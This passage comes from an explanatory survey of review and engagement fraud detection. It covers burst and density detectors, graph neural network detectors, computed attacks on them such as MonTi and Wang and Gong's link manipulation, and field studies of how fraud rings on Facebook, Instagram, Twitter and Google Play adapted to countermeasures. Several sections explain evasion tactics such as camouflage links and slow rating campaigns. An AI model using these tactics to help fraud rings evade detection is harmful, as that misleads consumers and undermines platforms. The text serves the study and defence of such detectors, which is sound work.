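The area of the triangle gives the number of ratings, N = *c*τ/(2Δt). Combining the two equations gives

τ = √(2NΔt(S<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>2</sub>) / (S<sub>1</sub>S<sub>2</sub>)).

Suppose each slot is one day long and a target's daily number of ratings normally changes by at most one from one day to the next. The ring then needs √80 days, or about nine, to post 20 ratings. If the normal change is a tenth as large, it needs about 28 days. Honest ratings that arrive during the campaign use up part of the triangle, so the ring needs longer.

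The required time grows with the square root of the order's size, so an order 100 times as large takes only 10 times as long. If the daily number of ratings normally changes by one from one day to the next, 2,000 ratings take 89 days. Many customers would accept that wait.

*Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes*, another version of the paper by Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos, says that HoloScope will catch any attack that takes less than this minimum time. The proof shows only that such an attack produces a steeper rise or fall than normal, which a successful product launch can also do. The formula also doesn't protect against a ring that knows the normal slopes and stays below them.

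In the BeerAdvocate test with planted rings, HoloScope kept an F-measure of at least 0.9 with up to 6,000 fake accounts, while M-Zoom and D-Cube did so only with up to 400. But Liu and colleagues timed the fake ratings to imitate a surge, so the test doesn't measure how well HoloScope detects slow campaigns.

They also ran HoloScope on 50.1 million links between users and messages on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, from December 2013. In February 2017, they checked the flagged accounts and treated the 3,957 that no longer existed as fraudulent. HoloScope had flagged 3,781 of them, and M-Zoom 1,963. They checked only accounts that at least one of the tested methods had flagged, so a slow ring that escaped every method would not appear in these figures.

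## Neural network detectors and computed attacks on them

The detectors described so far look for patterns that their designers chose, such as dense blocks or bursts. A graph neural network (GNN) instead learns from labelled examples, so it can detect patterns that nobody specified. But a ring can train a similar network and use it to calculate which changes to the graph would make fraudulent nodes pass as honest.

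### How averaging hides a fraudster

A GNN starts with a list of numbers for each node, called its features. For an account, these might include how many reviews it has posted and what share of them gave five stars. In each layer, the network averages the features of a node's neighbours, combines the average with the node's own features, and puts the result through a formula with weights learned during training. A second layer repeats this with the new values, so each node also receives information from its neighbours' neighbours. The last step turns the result into a probability of fraud.

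Many of the graphs used for this have only one type of node. In *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) built one from Amazon reviews, where the nodes are accounts and one kind of link joins any two accounts that reviewed the same product. In such a graph, each member of the running example has 19 neighbours, all fellow members.

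Suppose the only feature is a suspicion score of 0.8 for ring members and 0.1 for honest accounts. The average over a member's neighbours is then 0.8. If the member also reviews one bestseller that has 1,000 honest reviewers, the average falls to

(19 × 0.8 + 1,000 × 0.1) / 1,019 = 0.11

In the two-sided graph of raters and products, this camouflage review would be only one of the member's 11 ratings. Here it removes nearly all the evidence from the other 19 members, and only the account's own features still look suspicious.

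Fraudsters can end up among honest neighbours without trying. Dou and colleagues also built a graph of 45,954 Yelp reviews, of which Yelp's own filter had rejected 14.5 percent. They report that, on links between reviews that gave the same business the same number of stars, only 5 percent of a fake review's neighbours were also fake. *Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gives 19 percent for the same links. Random links would also give a fake review mostly honest neighbours, because most reviews are honest, but Dou and colleagues treat the low figure as a sign of successful camouflage. Links between reviews by the same user are much more informative, since about 90 percent of them join two reviews with the same label.

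In Dou and colleagues' tests, the graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN and one of the simplest, mixed all these links together and did badly. Its AUC was 0.52 on the Yelp reviews, close to guessing, and 0.74 on the Amazon accounts.

### Filtering neighbours

Dou and colleagues designed CARE-GNN to discard misleading neighbours before averaging. A small classifier first estimates how likely each node is to be fraudulent from the node's own features. For each kind of link separately, CARE-GNN then ranks a node's neighbours by how close their estimates are to the node's and keeps only the closest fraction.

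CARE-GNN starts by keeping half of the neighbours and changes that share in steps of two percentage points during training. It raises the share if the neighbours it kept were more similar than in the previous round, and lowers it otherwise. It stops adjusting once the changes mostly cancel out over 10 rounds.

If CARE-GNN kept half of the 1,019 neighbours, the ring member's average would rise only from 0.11 to 0.13, because about 490 honest accounts would remain. If it kept 2 percent, the 19 fellow members and one honest account would remain, and the average would be 0.77. But CARE-GNN keeps the same share for every node on a given kind of link, so an account with 30 neighbours would then be left with none or one. A ring that adds far more camouflage than most other fraudsters can therefore still dilute the average.

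The filter also depends on the member's own features. If a member's account looks honest, with a score of 0.1, its most similar neighbours are the 1,000 honest reviewers, so CARE-GNN keeps them and drops the rest of the ring.

CARE-GNN raised the AUC to 0.76 on Yelp and 0.90 on Amazon. On Amazon, though, the small classifier, which used no links, did about as well as the full network, so most of the useful information was in the features.

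PC-GNN, from 2021, also selects similar neighbours, and it addresses the rarity of fraud. A network that labelled every Yelp review honest would be right 85.5 percent of the time, so it could do well in training without finding any fraud. PC-GNN therefore picks its training examples to give fraudulent nodes more weight.

### Grouping neighbours by their labels

GAGA, the detector that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps all the neighbours and sorts them into those the platform has labelled fraudulent, those it has labelled honest and those without a label. It averages each group separately, and does the same for neighbours of neighbours and for each kind of link. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then learns how much weight to give each average.

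Suppose the platform has already labelled eight of the member's 19 fellow members as fraudulent and 400 of the 1,000 bestseller reviewers as honest. The averages are 0.8 for the fraudulent group, 0.1 for the honest group and 0.11 for the unlabelled group. Adding another thousand honest neighbours would not change the fraudulent group's average.

A new ring with no labelled members doesn't get this treatment, because all its accounts are in the unlabelled group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GAGA then works much like an ordinary average. GAGA's AUC on Yelp was 0.94 when 40 percent of the reviews had labels for training, 0.88 with 10 percent and 0.70 with 1 percent.

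Wang and colleagues compared the detectors on the same two datasets, with these AUC scores:

| Detector | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| PC-GNN | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| GAGA without grouping by label | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| GAGA | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Most of GAGA's lead over PC-GNN on Yelp comes from parts of its design other than grouping, since GAGA without grouping is already far ahead. The labels are also imperfect. On Yelp, a high score means that a detector's results match those of Yelp's filter, which may have missed well-hidden rings. On Amazon, the "fraudulent" accounts are those whose reviews got less than 20 percent helpful votes, and some may belong to people who just write unhelpful reviews.

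### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack changes the graph after the platform has trained its detector, while a poisoning attack corrupts the data used for training. The same camouflage reviews can do both if the platform labels the accounts that posted them as honest.

Attackers can change links between existing nodes or inject new nodes with their own features and links. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, consider injection more feasible because changing the existing graph takes privileged access. A rating ring has some of this access, since it can add or delete ratings from its old accounts, but it can't change other users' ratings.

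In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector's design and trained parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but can probe the detector with trial cases or train a surrogate model to stand in for it. The attacker can inspect and test the surrogate as often as they like, and hopes that whatever fools it also fools the real detector.

### An earlier attack on fake-account detectors

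Computed attacks on fraud detection didn't begin with GNNs. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, studied detectors that spread suspicion from account to account, much like belief propagation. The version they attacked gives each account a starting score, which is positive for known fakes, negative for known honest accounts and zero for the rest. It then repeatedly applies the rule

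score = starting score + *w* × (sum of the neighbours' scores)

and classifies an account as honest if its final score is negative.

If *w* is 0.01, as in Wang and Gong's experiments, an unlabelled ring member linked to 19 known fakes, each with a score of 0.5, has a score of 19 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.095 after one step. Twenty extra links to known honest accounts, each with a score of −0.5, would lower it to −0.005, so the member would pass as honest.

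The best links to change are harder to find in a real graph because every change affects other scores. Wang and Gong treated this as an optimization problem in which the attacker tries to make a set of fake accounts pass as honest at the lowest total cost. They tested the attack on a graph of 21 million Twitter users, using 100 fake accounts that the detector had caught. The attacker could change up to 20 links per account.

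Random changes let only 2 percent of the fake accounts escape detection. A simple rule, cutting links to other fakes and adding links to random honest accounts, let 40 percent escape, and the computed attack let 85 percent escape. A link in this graph means that two users follow each other, so a fake account can link to an honest user only if that user follows it. In another test, Wang and Gong therefore treated a link to an ordinary user as 100 times as hard to make as one between fakes, and a link to a hijacked account as 10 times as hard. The attack still let 82 percent escape.

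The attack worked with only part of the graph. On a graph of reviewers who trust each other, an attacker who knew 20 percent of the honest accounts did nearly as well as one who knew all of them. The attack also carried over to other detectors, but less well to those that work differently. In one test on a Facebook graph with artificial fake accounts, 94 percent of the fakes escaped the detector that the attack was built for, and 54 percent escaped a GCN. With an attack built for GCNs, 64 percent escaped the GCN and 22 percent escaped the other detector.

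On the Facebook graph, the attack also caused the detector to flag around 10 percent of honest accounts, up from 1 percent, probably because suspicion spread to them through the new links. Wang and Gong suggest training a classifier to recognize tampered links, but leave such defences to future work.

### What MonTi tries to do

Choi and colleagues presented MonTi at AAAI 2025 and said they knew of no earlier study of attacks on GNNs built for fraud detection. MonTi simulates a ring that already has some fraudulent nodes in the graph and adds new ones so that the detector classifies the existing ones as honest. The existing nodes are called protected nodes below, because "target" already means something else here.

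The three datasets cover different kinds of fraud. YelpChi contains roughly the same Yelp reviews that Dou and colleagues used. GossipCop-S contains news articles, with two articles linked if several of the same people tweeted both. LifeIns contains medical insurance claims from an unnamed company, with links chosen by experts.

The researchers had to decide which fraudulent nodes belonged to the same ring. On YelpChi, they grouped fake reviews that the same user wrote, or that were posted about the same business in the same month. On GossipCop-S, they grouped fake articles that the same user had tweeted. Someone who tweets several fake articles may believe them, so some of these "rings" probably involved no collusion.

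MonTi tries to minimize the number of protected nodes that the detector still calls fraudulent, with a limit on new nodes and another on new links. To set these limits, the researchers count the protected nodes and all their direct neighbours. If this total is B, the number of new nodes is

Δ = ρ × min(B, average B)

rounded to a whole number, with a minimum of one. The factor ρ is 5 percent for YelpChi and GossipCop-S and 20 percent for LifeIns. A group of fake Yelp reviews with B = 400 can therefore add 20 new reviews.

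The limit on links is the number of new nodes multiplied by an allowance per node. The allowance is either the average number of links of the protected nodes or a set fraction of the average for the whole graph, whichever is smaller. An average YelpChi review has about 168 links and the fraction is one half, so the 20 new reviews can have up to 84 links each, or 1,680 in total.

These budgets are large compared with the rings. On YelpChi, the average ring in the test data had 4.9 fake reviews to protect, while the average budget allowed 25 new reviews and 2,120 links. On GossipCop-S, the average ring had 11.6 articles, and the average budget allowed 52 new articles and 2,356 links.

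### Why it helps to plan all the new nodes together

MonTi learns to attack from a surrogate model, without querying the real detector. The surrogate estimates how a proposed set of new nodes would change the fraud scores of the protected nodes. In the more realistic of the main tests, the surrogate was a GCN and the real detector was CARE-GNN, PC-GNN or GAGA.

Most earlier tools added new nodes one at a time and gave each the same number of links. Because they fixed each node before creating the next, they couldn't design two new nodes together to support each other, and they couldn't give more links to the nodes where links would have more effect. They also chose a node's features and links one after the other, although the value of each depends on the other. A link to a protected node helps only if the new node's features pull the average in the right direction.

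MonTi uses a transformer to compare the protected nodes, some of their neighbours and the planned new nodes with each other, then produces all the new features and links at once. Choi and colleagues tested which parts mattered by replacing them with something simpler. The figures are the percentages of protected nodes on GossipCop-S that each detector classified as honest.

| Version of the attack | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
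|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.0 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| Complete MonTi | 88.8 | 89.9 | 43.7 |
| Same number of links for every new node | 87.3 | 88.7 | 42.2 |
| Random links | 79.6 | 81.4 | 39.3 |
| Features copied from random real nodes | 78.2 | 77.8 | 25.7 |

Letting some new nodes have more links than others added less than two percentage points. Even random links or copied features were enough to fool CARE-GNN and PC-GNN most of the time, but the attack barely worked against GAGA without computed features.

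### Results with a simple surrogate

The main tests with the GCN surrogate gave the following misclassification rates, again for protected nodes only. Each cell shows the percentage before and after the attack.

| Dataset | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | 48.0 → 88.4 | 55.6 → 89.4 | 21.7 → 41.3 |
| YelpChi | 29.8 → 55.6 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 28.0 → 29.6 |
| LifeIns | 16.4 → 18.6 | 16.2 → 19.8 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

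On the reviews, the attack was least effective against GAGA, gaining less than two points. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the way GAGA groups nodes by label. The new nodes have no labels, so they go into the unlabelled group and can't dilute the average of the known fraudsters. On the insurance claims, the attack was more effective against GAGA than against the other two detectors. Only 10 percent of the claims were available for training, compared with 40 percent of the nodes in the other datasets, so GAGA had fewer labels to group by. That may explain the result, but the insurance data also differ in other ways.

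A surrogate of the same type as the detector didn't always work better than a GCN. With a CARE-GNN surrogate, MonTi raised CARE-GNN's misclassification rate on YelpChi to only 31.9 percent, far lower than with the GCN. PC-GNN's rate rose to 69.9 percent with a PC-GNN surrogate and to 94.2 percent with the GCN. A network that discards many neighbours may be a poor guide to which new links would help the attack. Against GAGA, the matching surrogate worked better than the GCN, with a rate of 37.7 percent on YelpChi.

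### Small and large rings

Choi and colleagues conclude that large rings are especially dangerous to these detectors. They sorted the GossipCop-S rings by B, the number of protected nodes and their direct neighbours, and again used a GCN as the surrogate.

| Protected nodes and direct neighbours | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 48.0 → 58.7 | 54.5 → 61.6 | 16.4 → 28.0 |
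| 11 to 1,000 | 51.3 → 83.4 | 58.4 → 86.4 | 11.6 → 28.0 |
| More than 1,000 | 55.0 → 98.7 | 61.4 → 98.2 | 28.7 → 56.1 |

But B isn't the number of members. Three fake articles that many people shared could have more than 1,000 neighbours and so belong in the last row.

The budget also grows with B. By the formula above, each ring in the first row could add exactly one new node, with at most nine links. Each ring in the last row could add at least 50, with up to 47 links each. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether large rings are harder to detect or whether 50 new nodes have more effect than one. For the small rings, even a single new node raised CARE-GNN's misclassification rate by almost 11 points.

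### Could a real ring do this?

Some of the detectors were weak before the attack. PC-GNN classified 59 percent of the protected reviews on YelpChi as honest when nobody was attacking it, and it misclassified 17 percent of the other reviews in the test. The attack raised the 59 percent to 94 percent, but a platform that relied on this detector would have had a serious problem anyway. The attack hardly affected GAGA, the strongest of the three detectors on YelpChi.

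The simulated ring had access to the whole graph and some of the labels. This is plausible for public reviews, where anyone can see the business, date and star rating, but much less so for insurance claims, which only the insurer can see in full. The surrogate may also have been trained on better labels than a real ring could get, since the paper describes no difference between the surrogate's training data and the detector's.

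MonTi can choose each link separately, which a real reviewer can't do. On YelpChi, a new review automatically gets a link to every other review of the same business from the same month. A ring that wants one of these links has to accept all of them, including any to known fakes. Each of MonTi's feature values only has to lie between the lowest and highest values in the data, so some combinations may not correspond to any review a person could write. The version with copied features avoids this problem and still worked well against CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, though only on the news articles.

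The budgets limit the number of new nodes but don't include the cost of making them convincing. If each of the 25 new reviews needed its own three-star account, at the Dianping price of $6, the ring would spend about $150 to protect five fake reviews that earned it about $7.50. It could save money by using cheaper accounts or posting several reviews from each, but that would change the features and links that made the attack work.

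The attack counts as successful if the detector classifies the protected nodes as honest, even if it flags every node that the ring added. But if a platform deleted the added nodes, the protected nodes would lose their cover.

Finally, the researchers trained the detector once, before adding the new nodes, so it never learned from the attack. If moderators later identified some of those nodes as fraudulent, GAGA would move them from the unlabelled group to the fraudulent one. The links that had hidden the protected nodes would then count as evidence against them. Camouflage on honest products carries less of this risk, because a bestseller would still be honest if moderators identified the ring.

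### Defences and newer detectors

Choi and colleagues suggest several defences but don't test any. One is to check whether the neighbours of a suspicious node split into separate groups, such as new and older accounts, instead of judging each neighbour on its own. Another is to include simulated attacks in the detector's training.

A platform could also leave new nodes out of the averages until they reach a certain age. These nodes would still get their own fraud scores, but a ring would have to prepare its cover weeks or months in advance and maintain it. However, the platform would learn more slowly from honest newcomers, and the measure wouldn't stop hijacked accounts.

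Some newer detectors score higher, but on graphs that nobody attacked. *Mitigating Message Imbalance in Fraud Detection with Dual-View Graph Representation Learning* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.91 on YelpChi for the 2024 detector ConsisGAD and 0.81 for PC-GNN. Both scored below 0.57 on a third dataset, Comp, so a good score on review data may not predict performance on other data. Choi and colleagues left out three recent detectors because these can't classify nodes that arrive after training. A platform that used one of them would have to retrain it to classify new accounts, which would turn an evasion attack into a poisoning attack.

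Graph-based detectors are starting to use language models. *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026) argues that GNN detectors make poor use of text because they reduce it to simple or fixed features, and uses a language model's reasoning instead. This could help if, for example, an account's reviews contradict each other about where the reviewer lives. But text is still the easiest part of a review for a ring to change. MonTi produces only feature values, though, so a ring using it would still have to find or write reviews that match them.

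Adding new nodes, like other camouflage, doesn't lower the density score of the ring's original block. If a platform runs a density search alongside its GNN, the ring therefore has to hide from both, and MonTi's tests don't cover that case.

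## How human fraudsters adapted, and how long it took

MonTi's simulated ring faced a fixed detector, but real platforms keep changing theirs, so a ring that is well hidden one month may lose most of its accounts the next. How quickly it recovers depends on the people running it. Researchers have studied such recoveries on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, with the companies' participation, and have interviewed people who write fake reviews for Google's app store.

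### The four stages of adaptation

Adaptation time is how long a ring takes to regain a stated share of its former success. The ring has to notice a loss, find the cause, devise a change, and then apply it across its accounts.

Suppose a platform starts flagging accounts that share a phone, and suspends 12 of the 20 accounts in the running example. The ring notices after two days. It spends seven more days posting test ratings before it suspects the phones, and two more replacing them. The eight surviving accounts can then work safely and deliver 80 of the original 200 ratings. Building 12 replacement accounts takes another 30 days. The adaptation time is 11 days if success means recovering 40 percent of the former ratings, and 41 days if it means recovering all of them.

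*The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* summarizes a similar model from Tao Stein, Erdong Chen and Karan Mangla's paper on the Facebook Immune System, the company's defence against abuse. In the first two phases, the attack runs largely unhindered while the platform discovers it and prepares a response. In the third, the response has made the attack ineffective, but the attacker hasn't noticed yet. The fourth begins when the attacker notices and starts looking for a way around the defence. The third phase therefore corresponds to noticing a loss, and the fourth to the other three stages of adaptation.

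A ring can sometimes skip stages. If its habits already happen to evade the new detector, it doesn't need to change anything. If it constantly recruits new accounts, it may recover without learning why it lost the old ones. Both seem to have happened on Facebook.

### Ten weeks of countermeasures on Facebook

In November 2015, researchers began infiltrating Facebook "collusion networks", websites whose members receive Likes on their posts and in return let the site use their accounts to Like other members' posts. Each network is a very large closed ring. Members give the site an access token, a code that Facebook issues when a user connects an outside app and that lets whoever holds it act for the user. The networks couldn't get their own apps through Facebook's review, so they used tokens from legitimate apps with weak security settings, such as HTC Sense. Of the 100 most popular apps, 55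 had this weakness.

The researchers set up 22 honeypot accounts, decoys for observing fraudsters, and each joined a different network. Over about three months, the honeypots submitted more than 11,000 posts and received over 2.7 million Likes from 1,008,021 different accounts. The largest network, Hublaa, had at least 295,000 members, and the next largest, Official Liker, had at least 233,000. The true numbers may be higher because the networks chose accounts at random for each request, and some members may never have been chosen.

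From August to mid-October 2016, the researchers worked with Facebook to disrupt the networks. They first measured normal activity for about 10 days, then introduced one countermeasure after another and tracked the average number of Likes per post.

On day 12, Facebook cut the number of actions it allowed per token by more than a factor of ten. Official Liker's average fell from more than 400 Likes to less than 200 by day 16. It began to rise again about a week after the change and reached 350 by day 23. Hublaa's average didn't fall.

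The researchers suspected that both networks had so many tokens that they rarely needed to use any one repeatedly. That fits Hublaa, but it doesn't explain why Official Liker lost half its Likes at first. Official Liker may have overused some members' tokens, then spread its Likes across more members. In the first 22 days, the honeypots received Likes from 41,000 of its members, compared with 283,000 of Hublaa's.

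On day 23, Facebook cancelled a random half of the tokens that the honeypots had exposed. Both averages fell by about a fifth, from 320 to 250 for Hublaa and from 350 to 275 for Official Liker. They rose again over the next few days, probably because new and returning members kept submitting fresh tokens to get more Likes. The networks could recover this way without finding the cause or changing their methods.

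On day 28, Facebook cancelled all the tokens exposed so far and began cancelling half of the newly exposed ones each day. Average Likes per post dropped sharply on both Hublaa and Official Liker. Hublaa's average soon started to recover, while Official Liker's settled at around 100. From day 36, Facebook cancelled every newly exposed token daily. Hublaa's average declined for eight days, and its website closed on day 45. It reopened on day 51, averaging 120 Likes per post. Official Liker kept delivering between 110 and 192 Likes per post.

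Cancelling tokens couldn't stop the networks completely, because the honeypots identified only some of the new members. If 1,000 people submit tokens in a day and the honeypots identify 300 of them, the network still gains 700.

**Limits on internet addresses.** The networks sent their Likes to Facebook from their own servers, and Official Liker sent most of its Likes from a few internet addresses. On day 46, Facebook limited how many Likes each address could send through outside apps. Official Liker stopped working immediately, and the other popular networks except Hublaa had stopped by day 63. Hublaa stayed below the limits because it had more than 6,000 addresses. But all of them belonged to two hosting networks, so on day 70 Facebook began blocking Likes sent from those two through the vulnerable apps, which stopped Hublaa's Likes too.

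Facebook had also tried the lockstep detector SynchroTrap, starting on day 55. It had no major effect, even though the networks delivered Likes within a minute of a request, the kind of synchronized activity it was built to detect. The networks varied the accounts they used from post to post. Of the accounts that Liked the honeypots' posts, 76 percent of Hublaa's and 30 percent of Official Liker's did so no more than once. The networks also spread out each account's Likes, using the honeypot accounts for an average of 5 to 10 an hour. They had chosen accounts at random since the first measurements, so they probably didn't need to adapt to SynchroTrap.

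The researchers reported that the countermeasures kept working for more than six months. Official Liker and Hublaa must have noticed quickly that no Likes were getting through, and the cause was easy to guess. They may have lacked a cheap supply of new addresses, or decided that the business was no longer worth the cost.

These adaptation times are rough estimates. Facebook often introduced the next countermeasure before a network had fully recovered from the last one, and it left no comparable network undisturbed as a control. Some of the rises and falls may therefore have had other causes, such as a technical fault at Hublaa.

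### Instant and delayed countermeasures on Instagram

*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) describes a better-controlled experiment on Instagram. It covered five services that logged in with their customers' passwords and acted on their behalf. Two of them, Hublaagram and Followersgratis, were closed rings like the Facebook networks. The other three, Instalex, Instazood and Boostgram, used customers' accounts to follow strangers or like their photos in the hope that some would do the same in return. In tests with honeypot accounts, 10 to 16 percent of the follows were returned. The strangers weren't part of any agreement, so these three services weren't running rings, but they faced the same defences.

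Over 90 days, about a million accounts used Hublaagram, and DeKoven and colleagues estimated its revenue at nearly $900,000 a month. They left Followersgratis out of the experiment because Instagram's defences already stopped most of its activity, and treated Instalex and Instazood as one service because they couldn't tell the two apart.

The researchers set a daily limit on follows and likes for accounts acting from the hosting networks that the services used. Where ordinary users shared a network with a service, the researchers set the limit so that only 1 percent of ordinary accounts would exceed it. They divided all Instagram accounts into ten equal groups. In one group, Instagram immediately blocked every follow or like above the limit. In another, it let the extra follows through and removed them a day later. A third group served as a control. The researchers tested delayed removal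 only on follows because Instagram could not delay the removal of likes.

Over six weeks in 2017, Instagram tried two measures against the services. When it blocked follows, the services immediately cut back to just below the limit and then kept testing it. The speed suggests that software made the adjustment, and the researchers found that one service's openly available code could detect a block. When Instagram instead removed follows a day later, none of the services reacted.

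Hublaagram was the only service to react to blocked likes, and it took about three weeks. DeKoven and colleagues suggest that it may first have had to write software to detect the blocks. It also had the most to lose, since likes were its main source of income.

A service might not notice a test on a tenth of the accounts, so the researchers repeated it on 90 percent. They used delayed removal for about a week, then switched to blocking. Boostgram, which they present as typical, again did not react to the delayed removal and cut back once the blocking began.

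A service that cuts back to stay within a follow limit avoids failed attempts, which might otherwise draw attention, but it doesn't regain the follows it lost. Suppose a service attempts 100 follows a day for a customer and the platform blocks any beyond 60. The customer gets 60 follows whether the service keeps attempting 100 or cuts back to 60.

Over the following months, Instagram continued to block likes and remove follows after a delay. All of the services eventually moved their likes to other hosting networks, where the block didn't apply, and one used a large number of proxies, computers that relay traffic and hide where it comes from. DeKoven and colleagues don't give dates for these moves. After a few months, Hublaagram still couldn't reliably deliver likes, and it stopped accepting payments by listing everything as "out of stock".

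Instalex and Instazood eventually moved their follows back to the hosting network where Instagram was still removing follows a day after they were made, which is good evidence that the services hadn't noticed the removals. Customers were paying for follows that disappeared, so complaints might eventually have alerted the services, but apparently didn't during the study. DeKoven and colleagues recommend delayed removal partly because the delay makes it harder for a service to work out how it is being detected.

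### Account merchants after a mass suspension

Many fraudsters buy accounts instead of creating them, so a ring's recovery can depend on its suppliers. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, studied 27 merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts at a median price of four cents each. With Twitter's permission, they bought about 120,000 accounts over ten months and looked for signs that the same software had created them, such as similar names and email addresses and how quickly the registration form had been filled in. They used these signs to find several million more accounts, and Twitter suspended an estimated 95 percent of all the fake accounts the merchants had registered.

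Immediately afterwards, Thomas and colleagues placed new orders with the 10 merchants they believed had the largest stocks. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90 percent were already suspended. One merchant said that all the sellers had lost their stock and that he didn't know what Twitter had done. Another announced that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later, the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, of which 54 percent were already suspended.

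Prices hardly changed, but many of the accounts sold didn't work. At four cents per account, a buyer whose merchant didn't replace the dead ones effectively paid 40 cents for each working account just after the suspension and about nine cents two weeks later.

The merchants noticed the loss at once, but they may not have needed to understand it. Twitter had applied the new detector to existing accounts and was still working on adding it to the registration process, so merchants could probably restock by creating accounts the same way as before. We may therefore learn from the two weeks how fast they could produce accounts, but little about how fast they could evade a detector that checked every new registration.

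One merchant hardly changed its registration software during the study, and accounts from two early purchases were enough to recognize nearly all of its later accounts. Several others changed theirs at about the same times, around October and again around January. Thomas and colleagues suggest that these merchants used the same software and received an update, or that some were reselling accounts from others. If they shared software, one programmer could have helped many sellers adapt at once. But we don't know what prompted the changes, so we can't calculate how long the merchants took to adapt.

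### What fake reviewers know about the filter

For *The Art and Craft of Fraudulent App Promotion in Google Play*, Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 people in 2018 who were paid to promote apps in Google's app store. They also collected 1,164 account names from 39 other workers and examined the 21,767 reviews posted from those accounts. They didn't measure recovery times, but the interviews help explain why some stages of adaptation are slow.

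Noticing that a review has been deleted usually takes days. Some app developers check for 24 hours whether the reviews they bought are still online. One worker checks for two or three days, and another replaces any review that disappears within five to seven days. A third believes that Google takes 72 hours to verify a review. Most workers said that Google deleted less than 5 percent of their reviews, while four said 10 to 20 percent.

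Workers mostly had to guess why Google deleted their reviews. They blamed using one phone for several reviews of an app, logging in through a VPN (a service that hides a user's location), uninstalling the app too soon, or posting too many reviews from one account. One said that Google sometimes deleted genuine reviews and kept several fake ones from the same phone. Some customers paid $8 or $10 for a review from a new account that the worker would never use again, because they believed Google doesn't delete such reviews. Others insisted on old accounts.

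Such contradictory beliefs can survive because deletions are rare. Suppose a worker wants to test whether a new tactic reduces the share of deleted reviews from 10 to 5 percent. They would need about 430 reviews with each tactic to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At three reviews a day for a single app, that would take almost five months per tactic. A team promoting 30 apps at the same rate could do it in five days, so large operations can learn much faster if they keep good records. At least one of the workers tracked which accounts' reviews Google removed and chose accounts for new jobs accordingly.

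Devising a new tactic seems to be the easy part of adapting. One worker starts with about one review a day, rises to two a day after the first 10 reviews, and reaches three or four a day after 150. Others mix in some three-star reviews, keep an app installed for days after reviewing it, or write only a few words because they think longer reviews look paid for.

Putting a change into practice can take the longest, at least if it requires new accounts. Two workers let new accounts age for one or two months before posting from them. One said he had to wait at least three months before using the same phone number to verify another account. Workers can avoid these delays by holding accounts in reserve or buying them, and one claimed to have bought 47,000.

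The workers may not have been under much pressure to adapt. By May 2019, only 120 of the 1,164 accounts, or about 10 percent, had become inactive, and most of the 39 workers hadn't lost any. A few lost many, including one who lost 36 of 47.

The workers' statements may also be inaccurate, because some had reason to exaggerate their skills to potential customers. Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues later collected data directly from the Android devices of such workers and of regular users (*RacketStore*). Data like these could show when workers changed their habits. But calculating adaptation times would also require knowing when Google changed its filter, and Google keeps the filter's details secret.

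### The measured times compared

The table combines results from all four studies. "Recovery" has a different meaning in almost every row, so the times are not directly comparable.

| What the platform changed | What the fraudsters could observe | What "recovered" means here | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook limited actions per token | Official Liker delivered fewer Likes | 350 Likes per post, down from just over 400 | At most 11 days |
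| Facebook cancelled half of the exposed tokens | Tokens stopped working | Likes per post were rising again | A few days |
| Facebook cancelled all newly exposed tokens daily | Tokens stopped working | Hublaa's earlier average of 320 Likes per post | Not reached; 120 after 15 days |
| Facebook limited Likes per internet address | Official Liker's Likes stopped | Delivering Likes again | No recovery reported in over six months |
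| Facebook blocked two hosting networks | Hublaa's Likes stopped | Delivering Likes again | No recovery reported in over six months |
| Instagram blocked follows above a limit | Follows failed at once | Staying below the limit | Immediate |
| Instagram blocked likes above a limit | Likes failed at once | Staying below the limit (Hublaagram only) | About three weeks |
| Instagram kept blocking likes for months | Likes failed at once | Sending likes from networks without the block | No date given |
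| Instagram removed follows after a day | Follows succeeded, then disappeared | Any reaction | None in six weeks |
| Twitter suspended millions of merchants' accounts | Stock stopped working | 46 percent of delivered accounts worked | Two weeks |
| Google deleted some app reviews | Reviews disappeared, often within days | Not defined | Not measured |

The fraudsters' quickest reaction, on Instagram, probably came from software already in place, and it only limited the damage. Where fraudsters regained much of their output within days or weeks, they mostly seem to have used fresh tokens or accounts. A ring that buys its accounts may therefore adapt by changing its supplier, and in that case how fast it adapts depends on what is for sale.

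All the measured times come from platforms that cooperated with the researchers, because outsiders rarely know when a detector has changed. This limits the evidence to Twitter and Facebook, which also owns Instagram. The companies also avoided countermeasures that would harm legitimate users. For example, Facebook could have stopped the networks at once by disabling the vulnerable apps, but that would also have cut off millions of ordinary people.

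The fraudsters in these studies had also stayed in business. In the year before DeKoven and colleagues published their results, Instagram had worked to disrupt at least five other popular services, including Instagress and Mass Planner. Rahman and colleagues interviewed only workers with at least a year's experience and 100 completed jobs. The studies leave out people who gave up after their first big loss, so the typical fraudster probably adapts more slowly than the table suggests, if at all.

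However, a fraudster who seems to have given up may have started again elsewhere. A year after Facebook blocked Hublaa, Hublaagram was selling likes on Instagram. The similar name doesn't prove the same people ran both, but a study that follows only one service on one platform would miss such a move.

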